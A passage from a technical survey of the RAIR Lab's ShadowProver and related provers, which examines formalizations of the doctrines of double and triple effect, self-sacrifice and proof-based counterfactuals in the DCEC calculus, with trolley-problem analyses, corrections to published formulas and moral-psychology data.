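Govindarajulu and colleagues considered a direct comparison impossible because DCEC had no similar reasoning systems, but they planned to isolate fragments of the calculus that other provers could handle. However, the RAIR Lab's own overview, *Computational Reasoners*, whose references end in 2016, lists both ShadowProver and a program called TALOS as provers for DCEC*. Results from both on the same problems would have been a useful start.

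### Versions and upkeep

ShadowProver began as a Lisp program, which the RAIR Lab credits to Govindarajulu and Anders Maraviglia. A Java version existed by 2017, and the lab now presents that version as ShadowProver, although *Computational Reasoners* still describes the program as written in Lisp.

The RAIR Lab identifies the copy of *ShadowProver* on its GitHub account as the current one. According to the installation guide, the prover requires Java 8, released in 2014, and has been known not to work on newer versions. The prover downloads SNARK automatically. The Python interface, which runs in a Docker container, is on a separate branch that belongs to Govindarajulu. TPTP, a library of test problems whose maintainers also offer provers online, lists SNARK version 20120808r022, whose number looks like a date in August 2012.

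ShadowProver has recently been used in planning. Rozek and Bringsjord (2024) present Spectra, a planner for agents that have to reason about other agents' beliefs. It follows STRIPS, a classical format in which each action has preconditions and adds or deletes facts, but in Spectra a precondition can be a mental state. In an example from the RAIR Lab's *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition*, an agent may push a red button only if it believes that another agent agrees to push it. Spectra uses ShadowProver to reason in DCEC about each situation, so the prover's speed affects every plan. The lab lists large domains as a difficulty.

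The installation guides for ShadowProver and the RAIR Lab's *Spectra* conflict. Spectra's guide requires Java 17 and then has the user build ShadowProver on the same machine, despite the warning in ShadowProver's guide. Because Spectra depends on ShadowProver, somebody probably kept the prover working until 2024. Neither guide shows that anyone is developing ShadowProver in 2026.

*Eminence Prover*, a possible successor to ShadowProver, proves theorems in DCEC* and IDCEC, a related calculus for uncertain reasoning. It also uses shadowing, but it can call on a range of other provers, as Govindarajulu and colleagues had hoped to do. Its documentation includes no test results.

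### TALOS, MATR and HyperSlate

TALOS, named after the bronze giant of Greek myth, is a Python program built around SPASS, a resolution prover from outside the RAIR Lab. Users can run it themselves or, with a key, send problems to a server at Rensselaer. The lab's *TALOS* page describes it as fast on most proofs but calls its proof output "bare bones at best". ShadowProver only partly avoids this drawback, since the first-order steps of its proofs also come from a resolution prover. The code for the lab's *Talos* has no published releases.

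The Machina Arachne Tree-Based Reasoner (MATR) takes the idea of combining provers further. It uses natural deduction and divides the work among *codelets*, independent pieces of code that run at the same time on a common proof. One codelet might apply a single rule, while another might contain an entire theorem prover. In principle, a first-order prover and I_O could run side by side as separate codelets. The RAIR Lab's *MATR* page is now an archive. Development moved to the AMHR Lab at the University of South Florida, and according to the page, the program will be released publicly once it is stable.

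HyperSlate is for people who want to build proofs themselves. Its predecessor, Slate, uses SNARK and has been used in introductory logic courses at Rensselaer. The RAIR Lab's *Graphical Interactive Theorem Provers* describes how programs in the Slate family draw a proof as a network, with formulas as boxes and arrows from premises to conclusions. In the diagrams of the dinner party, each formula shows the assumptions it depends on, and the user can send a step to either a first-order reasoner or one for the cognitive calculus. HyperSlate is a commercial product. *Lazyslate*, an open-source program modelled on it, covers only propositional logic, so it cannot express the detective's story.

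## Formalizing the doctrine of double effect

In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used ShadowProver to test acts against the *doctrine of double effect*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine sometimes permits people to cause a serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. In the usual medical example, a doctor is allowed to give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that it could shorten her life, but is not allowed to kill her to end the pain.

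The doctrine suits a logic of mental states because its verdict depends partly on what the agent intends. Act utilitarianism, which judges an act only by its results, needs no operator for intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that the doctrine in a sense rises above disputes between ethical theories, since many legal systems use it and experiments suggest that ordinary people follow it.

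### The informal conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call an act compliant with the doctrine if and only if it meets these conditions:

- **C1**: The act is not forbidden. In a ranking of acts that runs from forbidden through neutral to obligatory, it is neutral or higher.
- **C2**: The net utility of the act is greater than some positive amount γ.
- **C3a**: The agent intends only the good effects.
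- **C3b**: The agent intends none of the bad effects.
- **C4**: The bad effects are not a means to the good effects.
- **C5**: If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left C5 out of the formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning. The threshold γ in C2 represents the traditional requirement that the good significantly outweigh the harm. The conditions presuppose a ranking of acts and a measure of utility, which someone has to supply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function already exists, and acknowledge that learning one may be very hard for a machine.

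### The formal conditions

In the formal version, DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H) means that agent a may perform an act of type α at moment t in situation σ. The background Γ includes the physics of the case and what the agent knows. The situation σ is a formula, and the *horizon* H is the last moment whose effects count.

Effects are fluents, such as *dead(P3)*, and the utility function μ assigns a number μ(f, y) to each fluent f at each moment y. Good fluents have positive utility and bad ones negative utility. Let α_I be the set of fluents that the act initiates and α_T the set that it terminates. An act can do harm by starting something bad or by ending something good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print the conditions as follows:

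- **F1**: Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
- **F2**: the sum, over every moment y from t + 1 to H, of [total μ(f, y) for f in α_I] − [total μ(f, y) for f in α_T] is provably greater than γ.
- **F3a**: for some good f_g in α_I or some bad f_b in α_T, and some moment y after t and no later than H, Γ proves I(a, t, holds(f_g, y)) or I(a, t, ¬holds(f_b, y)).
- **F3b**: for every bad f_b in α_I, every good f_g in α_T and every such y, Γ ⊬ I(a, t, holds(f_b, y)) and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬holds(f_g, y)).
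- **F4**: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(f_b, t1), holds(f_g, t2)) for every bad effect f_b and good effect f_g that hold at moments t1 and t2 after t and up to H. Three parallel formulas cover effects that consist in a fluent's *not* holding.

F1 is meant to ensure that the act is not forbidden. F2 adds up the value of what the act starts, subtracts the value of what it ends, and compares the result with γ. F3a requires the agent to intend at least one good effect, and F3b requires that one cannot prove the agent intends a bad one. The symbol ▷ in F4 means "is a means to".

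A remark attached to F3a adds that F2 should still hold when the only good effects counted are those the agent intends. Suppose someone diverts a trolley only because he likes the sound of the switch, and happens to save several lives. The doctrine should not excuse the resulting death, and with this remark it does not, because the pleasure of the sound does not outweigh a life.

Several of the printed formulas do not match their descriptions. (The corrections and counterexamples from here on are not the lab's.) F1 has a negation too many. In DCEC, O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(…)) means that the act is forbidden, and another "¬" in front means that it is not forbidden. As printed, an act passes F1 if nobody can prove that it is *not* forbidden. Every act that a consistent background provably forbids would pass, and an act that the background expressly exempts from prohibition would fail. The corrected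 condition is:

**F1, corrected**: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).

One could instead keep the negation and change ⊬ to ⊢, so that the act passes only if one can prove that no prohibition applies. This is more cautious, but nothing in the trolley background, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, would allow such a proof, and they report that both trolley acts satisfy F1. The same slip seems to occur elsewhere in the conference version, where the list of information needed from a system gives ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) under "Prohibitions", although this formula expresses the absence of a prohibition.

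Even the corrected F1 is weaker than C1. If the ranking has a grade for acts that are bad but not forbidden, such as a small discourtesy, those acts fail C1 and pass F1.

DCEC can express each clause of the predicate DDE, but not the predicate itself. The prover checks the clauses one at a time, and a person or program outside the logic combines the results. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede a drawback, which is that agents may not know that an act complies with the doctrine. They would like the logic to express that a knows that b knows that c's act complies, but this needs an operator for provability inside the logic, which is difficult to add safely.

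### When a harm is a means

The event calculus can express that an act had two effects, but not that one effect served to bring about the other. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore added ▷, drawing on the philosopher John Pollock's work on subjunctive reasoning. The idea is to remove the entities involved in the harm and see whether the good effect still comes about. If it does, the harm is a mere side effect; otherwise it is a means. The definition has three steps:

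1. ⊙(f) is the set of constants and function expressions in fluent f. In the examples by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, *hungry(jack)* yields *jack*, and *married(jack, sister(mary))* yields *jack*, *sister(mary)* and *mary*.
2. ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of formulas in Γ that contain none of the terms in θ. It describes the world without those entities. If things can have several names, a longer version also drops formulas that contain any term provably equal to one in θ.
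3. Γ ⊢ ▷(holds(f, t1), holds(g, t2)) if and only if Γ proves that t2 > t1 and, if Γ proves holds(f, t1) and holds(g, t2), then Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬holds(g, t2).

The minus sign in the third step is a mistake. ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is already the background without the entities in the harm, so subtracting it from Γ leaves only the formulas that *do* mention them. If f is the death of the man on the bridge, the prover would have to work out what happens to everyone else from facts about him alone, without a trolley. The conference version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appears to have the same expression. Their own explanation, that one removes formulas containing entities involved in f, fits the corrected test:

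**"Means", corrected**: Γ proves t2 > t1, holds(f, t1) and holds(g, t2), and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬holds(g, t2).

This version also replaces the "if … then" with "and". With "if … then", a harm that never happens would count as a means to everything that comes later, because a conditional with a false first part is true. This error does not affect F4, which considers only effects that hold. However, F4 requires a proof of ¬▷, while the definition specifies only when ▷ is provable. The simplest repair is to require Γ ⊬ ▷(…), so that a harm satisfies F4 unless one can prove that it was a means. F4 would then depend on the absence of a proof, as F1 and F3b do.

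Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and illustrate it with a window. If someone breaks a window by throwing a stone at it, removing the stone prevents the breakage, so the throw was a means to it. If someone instead hits the window with a bat, removing the entities in that event removes both the bat and the window, and a window that does not exist cannot break. They comment that the definition still works in this case but is no longer intuitive. Strictly, the stone example has the same defect, because the window is also an entity in the event of throwing a stone at it.

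Shared entities can also produce wrong verdicts. The robot medic's dilemma has one, the Marine, whom traction will hurt but keep alive. His pain is a side effect of the treatment, and the definition tests this by removing every formula that mentions him. Suppose that the good effect is *alive(marine)* and that a fluent is false unless something makes it true. The removal then makes *alive(marine)* false, so his pain counts as a means to his survival and F4 forbids the treatment. If the designer instead expresses the good effect as *dead(marine)* being false, the removal does not make *dead(marine)* true, and F4 permits the treatment.

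The result of F4 depends on how the designer groups facts into formulas, though not on the order in which she writes them. Suppose Γ contains the single formula "the trolley starts on track 1 and the man on the bridge is alive". Removing everything that mentions the man also removes the trolley, and then nobody on the track dies, so pushing him passes F4. If the designer splits the formula into two, pushing him fails. The two backgrounds are logically equivalent, so a sound test should give the same result for both.

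Another difficulty is that the definition removes a person, even though the doctrine concerns the harm to that person. Suppose a man unlocks a railway switch in the morning and later stands on the side track. The agent throws the switch to save two people, and the trolley kills the man. His death did nothing to save them. But without him the switch would have stayed locked and the two would have died, so under the definition his death counts as a means.

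This feature does help with the problem of *closeness*, an old objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the criticisms of the doctrine. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley could claim to need only his body on the track and not his death, and philosophers dispute whether the death is then a means. Because the definition removes the whole man, pushing him fails the test whether or not his death was necessary.

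For STRIPS-style planners such as Spectra, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch another definition of means. An effect e1 is a means to e2 if e1 is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e2. Under this definition, a plan with only one action has no means, so the one-action plan of pushing the man would pass. The definition also counts unrelated facts as means. For example, if one action requires a closed door and the next waters a plant, the closed door is a means to the watered plant.

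### The trolley cases

Both simulations have a trolley loose on track 1, where P1 stands at position 4 and P2 at position 5, unable to move in time. In the *switch* case, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 of track 1 to position 0 of track 2, where P3 stands at position 3. In the *push* case there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1, which kills him and stops the trolley. The fluent *dead(P)* has utility −1 for each person P, every other fluent has utility 0, and γ is 0.5. Philosophers usually put five people on the track, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that any number above one works.

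If nobody acts, the trolley is at position 23 of track 1 at moment 23, so it moves one position per moment. The paper calls the moment of decision *now* and fixes no horizon. To work through the conditions, suppose that the agent throws the switch at moment 3 or pushes P3 at moment 2, and that the horizon H is 10. If the agent does nothing, P1 dies at 4 and P2 at 5. P3 dies at 6 if the agent throws the switch, and at 3 if the agent pushes him.

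| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing P3 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, corrected | passes: no premise forbids it | passes: no premise forbids it |
| F2, as printed | fails: −7 | fails: −8 |
| F2, compared with inaction | passes: +8 | passes: +5 |
| F3a, compared with inaction | passes: the agent intends to save P1 and P2 | passes, for the same reason |
| F3b | passes: no proof that the agent intends P3's death | passes, for the same reason |
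| F4, corrected | passes: P1 and P2 live even without P3 | fails: without P3 they die |

The misprint in F1 cannot be detected here because the printed and corrected versions both pass. The background, as described, contains neither a prohibition on either act nor a statement that none applies.

The printed formulas conflict most clearly with the reported results in F2. Among the fluents that have a utility, the two acts initiate only *dead(P3)*. Neither act terminates a death, because P1 and P2 are alive when the agent acts, and preventing a fluent does not terminate it. The printed sum therefore includes P3's death but not the saving of the others. If α_I covers only immediate effects, such as the trolley's being on track 2, the sum is 0, which is also below 0.5.

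The lab must have calculated F2 differently. It ran each simulation with and without the act, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that these runs help them compute F2. This suggests a comparison with inaction. Say that an act *adds* a fluent at moment y if the fluent holds at y when the agent acts but not when it does nothing, and *removes* a fluent in the reverse case. Then:

Under the corrected F2, [total μ(f, y) for fluents added at y] − [total μ(f, y) for fluents removed at y], summed over every y from t + 1 to H, must be provably greater than γ.

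After the switch, there is one fewer death at moment 4, two fewer at moment 5, and one fewer at each of the five moments from 6 to 10, for a total of 8. After the push, there is one more death at moment 3, no difference at moment 4, and one fewer at each of the six moments from 5 to 10, for a total of −1 + 0 + 6 = 5.

These totals count each death again at every moment, so delaying a death raises the total. Suppose the agent at the switch intends to save only P1. If we leave out the unintended rescue of P2, as the remark on F3a requires, the agent exchanges one death for another. Yet the sum is 2, well above the threshold, because P3 dies two moments later than P1 would have. Counting each death only once would give 0 in this case and +1 for both original acts.

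F3a needs the same comparison with inaction. As printed, it has no good effect to count, because no fluent has positive utility and neither act ends a fluent with negative utility. With the comparison, P1's not being dead at moment 10 is a good effect, and F3a then depends on whether the agent intends it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume a duty to save both people as a premise, though they would have preferred to derive it. They say this is closer to experiments that explicitly ask people to save the victims. The rules derive from this duty an intention that there be no moment at which P1 is dead and none at which P2 is. F3a requires an intention about a particular moment. Deriving that from the general intention takes only elementary logic, but the March 2017 rules let agents draw consequences only from what they know or believe, not from what they intend.

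A rule that lets agents intend whatever follows from their intentions by logic alone would fill the gap. The rule must not also use the background Γ, which in the switch case implies that P1 and P2 can survive only if the trolley goes to track 2 and kills P3. An agent that intended everything its aims imply given Γ would intend P3's death, and F3b would fail for every harm that the agent could not avoid.

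With P3's death as the harm and P1's survival as the good, the F4 test removes every formula that mentions P3, since ⊙(*dead(P3)*) contains only him. In the switch case, this deletes his position on track 2. The trolley still goes to track 2 and P1 still lives, so P3's death is a side effect. In the push case, the test also deletes the push, since that act mentions P3. Nothing then stops the trolley and P1 dies at moment 4, so P3's death counts as a means.

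Under the definition as printed, the prover would keep only the formulas about P3 and could not prove that P1 dies, so pushing would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that pushing fails, which suggests that their program does not contain the mistake.

The published measurements are:

| | Switch case | Push case |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
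| Simulating events with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, so all the reported steps add up to a little over four seconds. F4 took about nine times as long for the switch as for the push. This may be because the prover can stop in the push case once it proves that P1 dies, whereas in the switch case no proof exists and the search must run until it fails.

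F4 alone separates the two cases, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out. This weakens the simulations as evidence for the calculus, because F4 does not depend on what anyone believes, knows or intends. Checking it requires only the event calculus and a way to delete formulas. A better test of DCEC would vary the agent's mental states and keep the events the same. For example, if the agent at the switch has a grudge against P3 and intends his death, throwing the switch fails F3b, although the trolley, the tracks and the deaths are unchanged.

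Other researchers had already automated the doctrine with logic programming. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wrote a simplified event calculus as a logic program, added a model of causation and tested it on the trolley problem and double effect. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used counterfactuals to decide whether a harm is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that both systems are extensional and so risk contradictions like the detective's. But that risk arises only when a problem depends on how an agent describes someone, and neither trolley case does.

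### Stronger versions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe several ways to strengthen the doctrine, including lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon does strengthen F3b and F4, since more moments mean more harms to check, but not F2 or F3a. The corrected sum for the push is −1 at horizons 3 and 4, 0 at horizon 5 and 1 at horizon 6, so a longer horizon turns a failure into a pass. This happens because the benefits of the push come after its harm. F3a also becomes easier to satisfy, since the agent needs to intend only one good effect at some moment within the horizon.

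They also suggest that the horizon could be infinite if the formalization is done with care. F2 would need particular care because an act that leaves one fewer person dead at every later moment would have an infinite total utility, which exceeds any threshold γ. Making utilities shrink over time or counting each effect only once would avoid this.

Another way is to require that an agent comply at all times, not only in a single act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write this as "for all α and t, DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)". Taken literally, the formula requires every act *available* to the agent to comply, so nobody able to push P3 could satisfy it, however well they behaved. It should cover only the acts the agent performs. Even then, closing a door would fail, since its net utility is not above γ. The requirement makes sense only for acts that cause some harm, which are the acts the doctrine is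 about.

The widest version would require compliance in every situation. Because situations are formulas, this means quantifying over formulas, which the 2017 calculus does not allow.

### What people judge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine partly because they expect people to want machines that resolve dilemmas as humans do and can justify their decisions. Their main evidence comes from *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a study that presented moral dilemmas to about 5,000 website visitors. In one dilemma, 89% of respondents judged it permissible for Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, to turn the train away from five people towards one. In another, 11% judged it permissible for Frank to stop the train by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge.

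The lab simulated a version of this pair. But Hauser and colleagues point out that the cases differ in at least three ways. Frank uses the man's death as a means, touches his victim, and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Someone who objected only to physical contact would give the same answers as someone who followed the doctrine.

Hauser and colleagues therefore designed a second pair of cases, in which Ned and Oscar both throw a switch. Hitting the one man is the means of saving the five in Ned's case and a side effect in Oscar's. Here 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% Oscar's. The distinction affects people's judgments, but the gap is 16 points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank. Most respondents also accepted Ned's act, which F4 would forbid. Triple effect, a refinement of the doctrine, is meant to handle such cases.

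Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated the factors more systematically. They asked 332 people to rate acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory) in pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In all six pairs that varied intention, people rated harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. Five of the differences were between 0.24 and 0.50 points, and the sixth was 1.12. In the runaway boxcar stories, the difference between means and side effect was 0.50 points, and the difference between pushing the man by hand and dropping him with a lever was 1.07. Contact therefore probably explains a good deal of the reaction to the push case, and F1 to F4 have no condition for it.

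Both studies also found that people have trouble explaining these judgments. In the 2006 study, only 32% of the explanations for the intention pairs could account for the ratings, compared with 81% when the difference was between acting and failing to act. Hauser and colleagues could analyse 23 people's explanations for Ned and Oscar, and found 20 of them insufficient. A prover that cites F4 would thus give a reason that most people who share its verdict cannot state. That could be an advantage for a machine that has to justify its decisions, but it means that these studies do not show that people accept the doctrine as a principle. Cushman and colleagues found that some participants rejected the contact principle when they had to defend it, although their own ratings followed it.

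Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that participants in the 2007 study adhered to the doctrine regardless of their ethical views, their backgrounds or the order of the dilemmas. Hauser and colleagues report something close to this for Denise and Frank, although 2,218 of the 2,646 respondents in that comparison came from the United States. Order mattered a lot for Ned and Oscar. The figures of 56% and 72% come from people who saw one of the cases first. Of those who judged both in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers, presumably because the stories look so alike.

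Hauser and colleagues stress that they studied judgments, not behaviour. Their participants also judged human agents, while the lab wants to apply the doctrine to robots. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2015 experiment in which Bertram Malle and colleagues presented the same kind of dilemma with either a human or a robot as the main actor and found that people judged the two differently.

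## Triple effect, self-sacrifice and counterfactuals

Double effect forbids some acts that most people accept, such as Ned's, in which a sixth man's death is the means of saving five others. It also forbids some that people admire, such as dying to save others. The RAIR Lab has tried to accommodate both kinds of act, and it has formalized C5, the condition that it left out of the double-effect paper. (The counterexamples and repairs below are not the lab's unless a sentence credits it with them.)

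### The looping track

In 1985 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson varied the trolley problem by bending the side track into a loop. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where one man is standing. The side track rejoins the main track on the far side of the five, so if it were empty, the trolley would go round and kill them from behind, but the man's body stops it. The bystander's plan works only if the trolley hits him, so the harm is a means to saving the five. Yet turning the trolley seems to many people no worse than it would be without the loop, and many moral philosophers think the case refutes double effect as an explanation of our judgments about trolleys.

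Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect*, set out in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), distinguishes acting *in order to* produce an effect from acting *because* the effect will occur. In her example, a woman wants to give a party but would not do so if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and stay to help. Feeling indebted is slightly unpleasant, and she gives the party only because her guests will feel this way, but not in order to make them feel it. So besides the effects that an agent intends and those that she merely foresees, there are effects that she counts on without intending them.

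Kamm treats the loop in the same way. Turning the trolley removes the threat that the five already faced, and hitting the man on the loop happens to remove the new threat that turning it creates. The bystander acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to make it hit him. This reasoning does not excuse someone who pushes a man off a bridge, because the push saves no one unless the trolley hits him. The argument depends on whether one can rely on a harm without intending it. A critic could say that a bystander who checks that the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley before throwing the switch has made hitting him part of the plan.

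### Whether double effect already covers the loop

In the double-effect paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as permitting acts that use harm as a means, as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. They write that their version of double effect "subsumes" the doctrine through C4. But C4 forbids harm as a means, so it rules out the acts that triple effect was meant to allow. The claim is true only in the sense that triple effect permits every act that their version of double effect permits. A robot that applied F1 to F4 would not turn the trolley onto the loop.

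We can check this by adding a loop to the lab's trolley world. Suppose track 2 curves back so that, if nothing stops it, the trolley reaches P2 at moment 12 and P1 at moment 13. The agent throws the switch at moment 3, and the trolley hits P3 at moment 6 and stops. The F4 test removes every formula that mentions P3 and checks whether P1 and P2 survive. They do not, so P3's death counts as a means.

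| | Switch | Loop | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F4, corrected, long horizon | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| F1 to F3 without F4 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Triple effect | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

If F4 is deleted from double effect, pushing P3 also passes, so the result isn't triple effect. F3b should rule out the push, but it does so only if the prover can derive an intention to harm, and no printed rule derives an intention to use a means from an intention to reach an end. A rule that did this for every means would rule out the loop case as well as the push. Formalizing Kamm's doctrine requires distinguishing between acting because an effect will occur and acting in order to bring it about, but DCEC has only one operator for intention.

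F4 gives Kamm's verdicts if the horizon is short. At horizon 10 the trolley has not yet come round the loop, so P1 and P2 are alive even without P3, and the act passes. Pushing P3 still fails, because without him P1 dies at moment 4. A short horizon works because it limits the test to the threat that existed before the agent acted. A designer could impose this limit directly by testing only whether the harm was needed to remove the original threat. That test would be closer to Kamm's reasoning than the published conditions are, though a short horizon in general would also hide real harms.

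In their conclusion, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim the first computational simulations of "the doctrine", by which they apparently mean triple effect. However, they simulated only the switch and push cases, on which double and triple effect agree, and not the looping case that they cite as the reason for triple effect. Logic programs had also applied both doctrines to trolley problems by 2009. The RAIR Lab's publication list includes a seven-page paper from 2018, *Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect*, by Matthew Peveler, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. Its title suggests that the lab no longer thought C4 had settled the matter.

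### Self-sacrifice

Suppose that the agent beside the track has nobody to push but can step in front of the trolley herself. Her death would be the means of saving P1 and P2, so C4 forbids it just as it forbids pushing P3. To allow such acts, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Doctrine of Double Effect*, introduced a revised doctrine, DDE*, which they had first presented at a conference in 2017. The 2019 paper on theorem proving by Govindarajulu and colleagues states its conditions informally. They differ from the original ones in three ways:

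- C1 now requires the agent to *believe*, at the time of the act, that the act is not forbidden.
- C2 now requires the agent to *believe* that the act's net utility is greater than γ.
- C4 still forbids using bad effects as a means, unless the agent *knows* that they are confined to the agent itself.

The exception in C4 matters even for people who don't use their own suffering as a means. When a firefighter is burned while carrying a child out of a burning house, her burns do nothing to save the child, but they count as a means under F4 because removing the firefighter also removes the rescue. Without the exception, F4 would forbid nearly every rescue in which the rescuer gets hurt.

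With the exception, the rescue is permissible if the burns are the only harm. But if she also knocks over a neighbour on the stairs, the exception no longer applies, because the bad effects are not confined to her. Her burns then make the rescue impermissible again, although neither harm was a means in the ordinary sense. Applying the exception to each effect separately would solve this.

The exception also keeps C2. With the utilities from the trolley simulations, a parent who dies to save one child produces a net utility of 0 if the parent's death and the child's count equally. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so DDE* does not permit the sacrifice. A designer could avoid this by giving the agent's own death less weight, but would have to justify doing so.

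Restating C1 and C2 as beliefs has advantages, since people have to act on what they believe, and under the 2017 version an agent might not know that its own act complied. But a robot with a faulty moral code that believes its forbidden acts are allowed would pass the restated C1. Contradictory beliefs are worse, since an agent that has them believes everything, including that every act is allowed and beneficial. The original C1 is safer for a lab that wants proofs to guarantee good behaviour, and the lab could require both versions.

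### Knowing that the victim is oneself

The exception in C4 requires a belief about oneself *as* oneself, which philosophers call a *de se* belief. Suppose Jack works in a cabin on the side track, from which he can operate the switch. After a blow to the head, he cannot remember his name or where he is, and he assumes he is somewhere safe. A duty sheet on the desk lists Jack, in the cabin, as the only person on the side track. He turns the trolley onto the side track, where it will hit the cabin and stop, so two people will live.

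The harm falls only on him, but he has not sacrificed himself. As far as he knows, he has used a stranger's death as a means, which C4 forbids. Let *only(x)* mean that the harm falls on x alone. Three statements that look alike come apart:

1. *only(jack)*. True: he is the only victim.
2. K(jack, t, *only(jack)*). True: he has learned it from the duty sheet.
3. K(jack, t, *only(jack\*)*). False: he does not know that he himself is the only victim.

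In the 2014 notation, *jack\** stands for Jack as himself. An exception based on statement 1 or statement 2 would excuse Jack, so the condition has to use statement 3. Making "knows" a modal operator blocks the step from "the man in the cabin" to "Jack", but this is not enough, because Jack knows the statement under his own name without recognizing himself in it. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore require de se operators in any logic for such principles.

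The condition also requires knowledge, which in DCEC implies truth. If Jack believed he was the man in the cabin, but the man was his colleague Tom, the exception would not apply, whatever Jack intended. This standard is stricter than that of C1 and C2, which require only belief.

### The reluctant agent

C5 requires that, if an act has bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act. The double-effect paper takes this clause from a 1988 article by the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian. C5 excludes someone who does not intend P3's death but has always hoped to come across a runaway trolley and a switch. C3b does not exclude this person, but it does exclude a self-driving car in another of the paper's examples, which has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. When that car has to choose between hitting a human and hitting a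 dog, it fails C3b, while a car without the intention is permitted to hit the dog.

In their October 2017 paper on counterfactuals, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord divide C5 into two parts:

- **C5a**: The agent desires that the current situation be different.
- **C5b**: The agent believes that if it were in a different situation, it would not perform the act.

They cite a 2014 study by Migliore and colleagues in which people gave answers of this form about moral and non-moral situations, and took longer over the moral ones. This is some evidence that people reason counterfactually about moral dilemmas, but not that they think an act is permissible only if the agent is reluctant.

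C5b is a *counterfactual conditional*, a claim about what would happen if something false were true. The "if" of classical logic cannot express it, because a classical conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The agent is not in a different situation, so "if it is in a different situation, it does not throw the switch" and "if it is in a different situation, it throws the switch" are both true. In the philosopher David Lewis's well-known account, "if φ were true, ψ would be true" holds when ψ is true in the possible world most similar to ours in which φ is true. The lab rejects possible worlds and defines counterfactuals in terms of proofs.

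### Counterfactuals by proof

Write φ ↪ ψ for "if φ were true, ψ would be true". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition is that Γ ⊢ φ ↪ ψ if and only if φ is contradictory by itself, or there is a set Γ′ such that:

1. Γ′ is a subset of Γ,
2. Γ′ together with φ is consistent, and
3. Γ′ together with φ proves ψ.

To evaluate φ ↪ ψ, one drops enough of the background to make the rest consistent with φ, then checks whether ψ follows. For a counterfactual inside an agent's beliefs, the background is what the agent believes. An elimination rule lets one infer ψ from φ and φ ↪ ψ.

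Their sample problem has two premises, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The prover should derive "if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human", and it can do so by dropping the premise that Socrates is human and keeping the general law. But the definition accepts any suitable subset of the premises, so one can also drop the law and keep the premise that Socrates is human. That premise is consistent with his not being mortal, so the definition also yields "if Socrates were not mortal, he would be human".

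This example refutes two principles in the paper. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that if φ ↪ ψ₁ and φ ↪ ψ₂ are provable, so is φ ↪ (ψ₁ and ψ₂). In the example, this would mean that if Socrates were not mortal, he would be both human and not human, which no consistent set can prove. They also give a proof of one of John Pollock's principles, that φ ↪ ψ and φ ↪ χ together yield (φ and ψ) ↪ χ. In the example, this would mean that if Socrates were human and not mortal, he would not be human. Their proof fails because they assume that φ is consistent with all of Γ if it is consistent with the subset Γ′.

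The definition also depends on how the designer divides facts into formulas, as the F4 test does. If we join the two premises about Socrates with "and", the only subset consistent with his not being mortal is the empty one, so neither conditional is provable. Giving general laws priority over particular facts would yield the conclusion that Socrates would not be human. This approach resembles older theories in which a conditional rests on a set of laws, and it would require someone to specify which formulas are laws.

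Several of the paper's other results are sound, such as that φ ↪ ψ follows whenever φ logically implies ψ. Another concerns sentences such as "if Ann had gone to the doctor or taken medicine, she would not be sick". We would normally infer both that going to the doctor would have been enough and that taking medicine would have been enough. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that at least one of these follows. To prove that both follow, they assume that Γ does not rule out either possibility, but a counterfactual is usually about something that did not happen. They also assume that new premises never remove old conclusions, which the double-effect paper denies for DCEC because of the event calculus.

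### Testing the conditional

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built 16 small problems with between 2 and 15 premises each, and timed ShadowProver on three conditionals per problem:

| Conditional | Mean time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual that should be provable | 2.5 s | 0.4 to 11.1 s |
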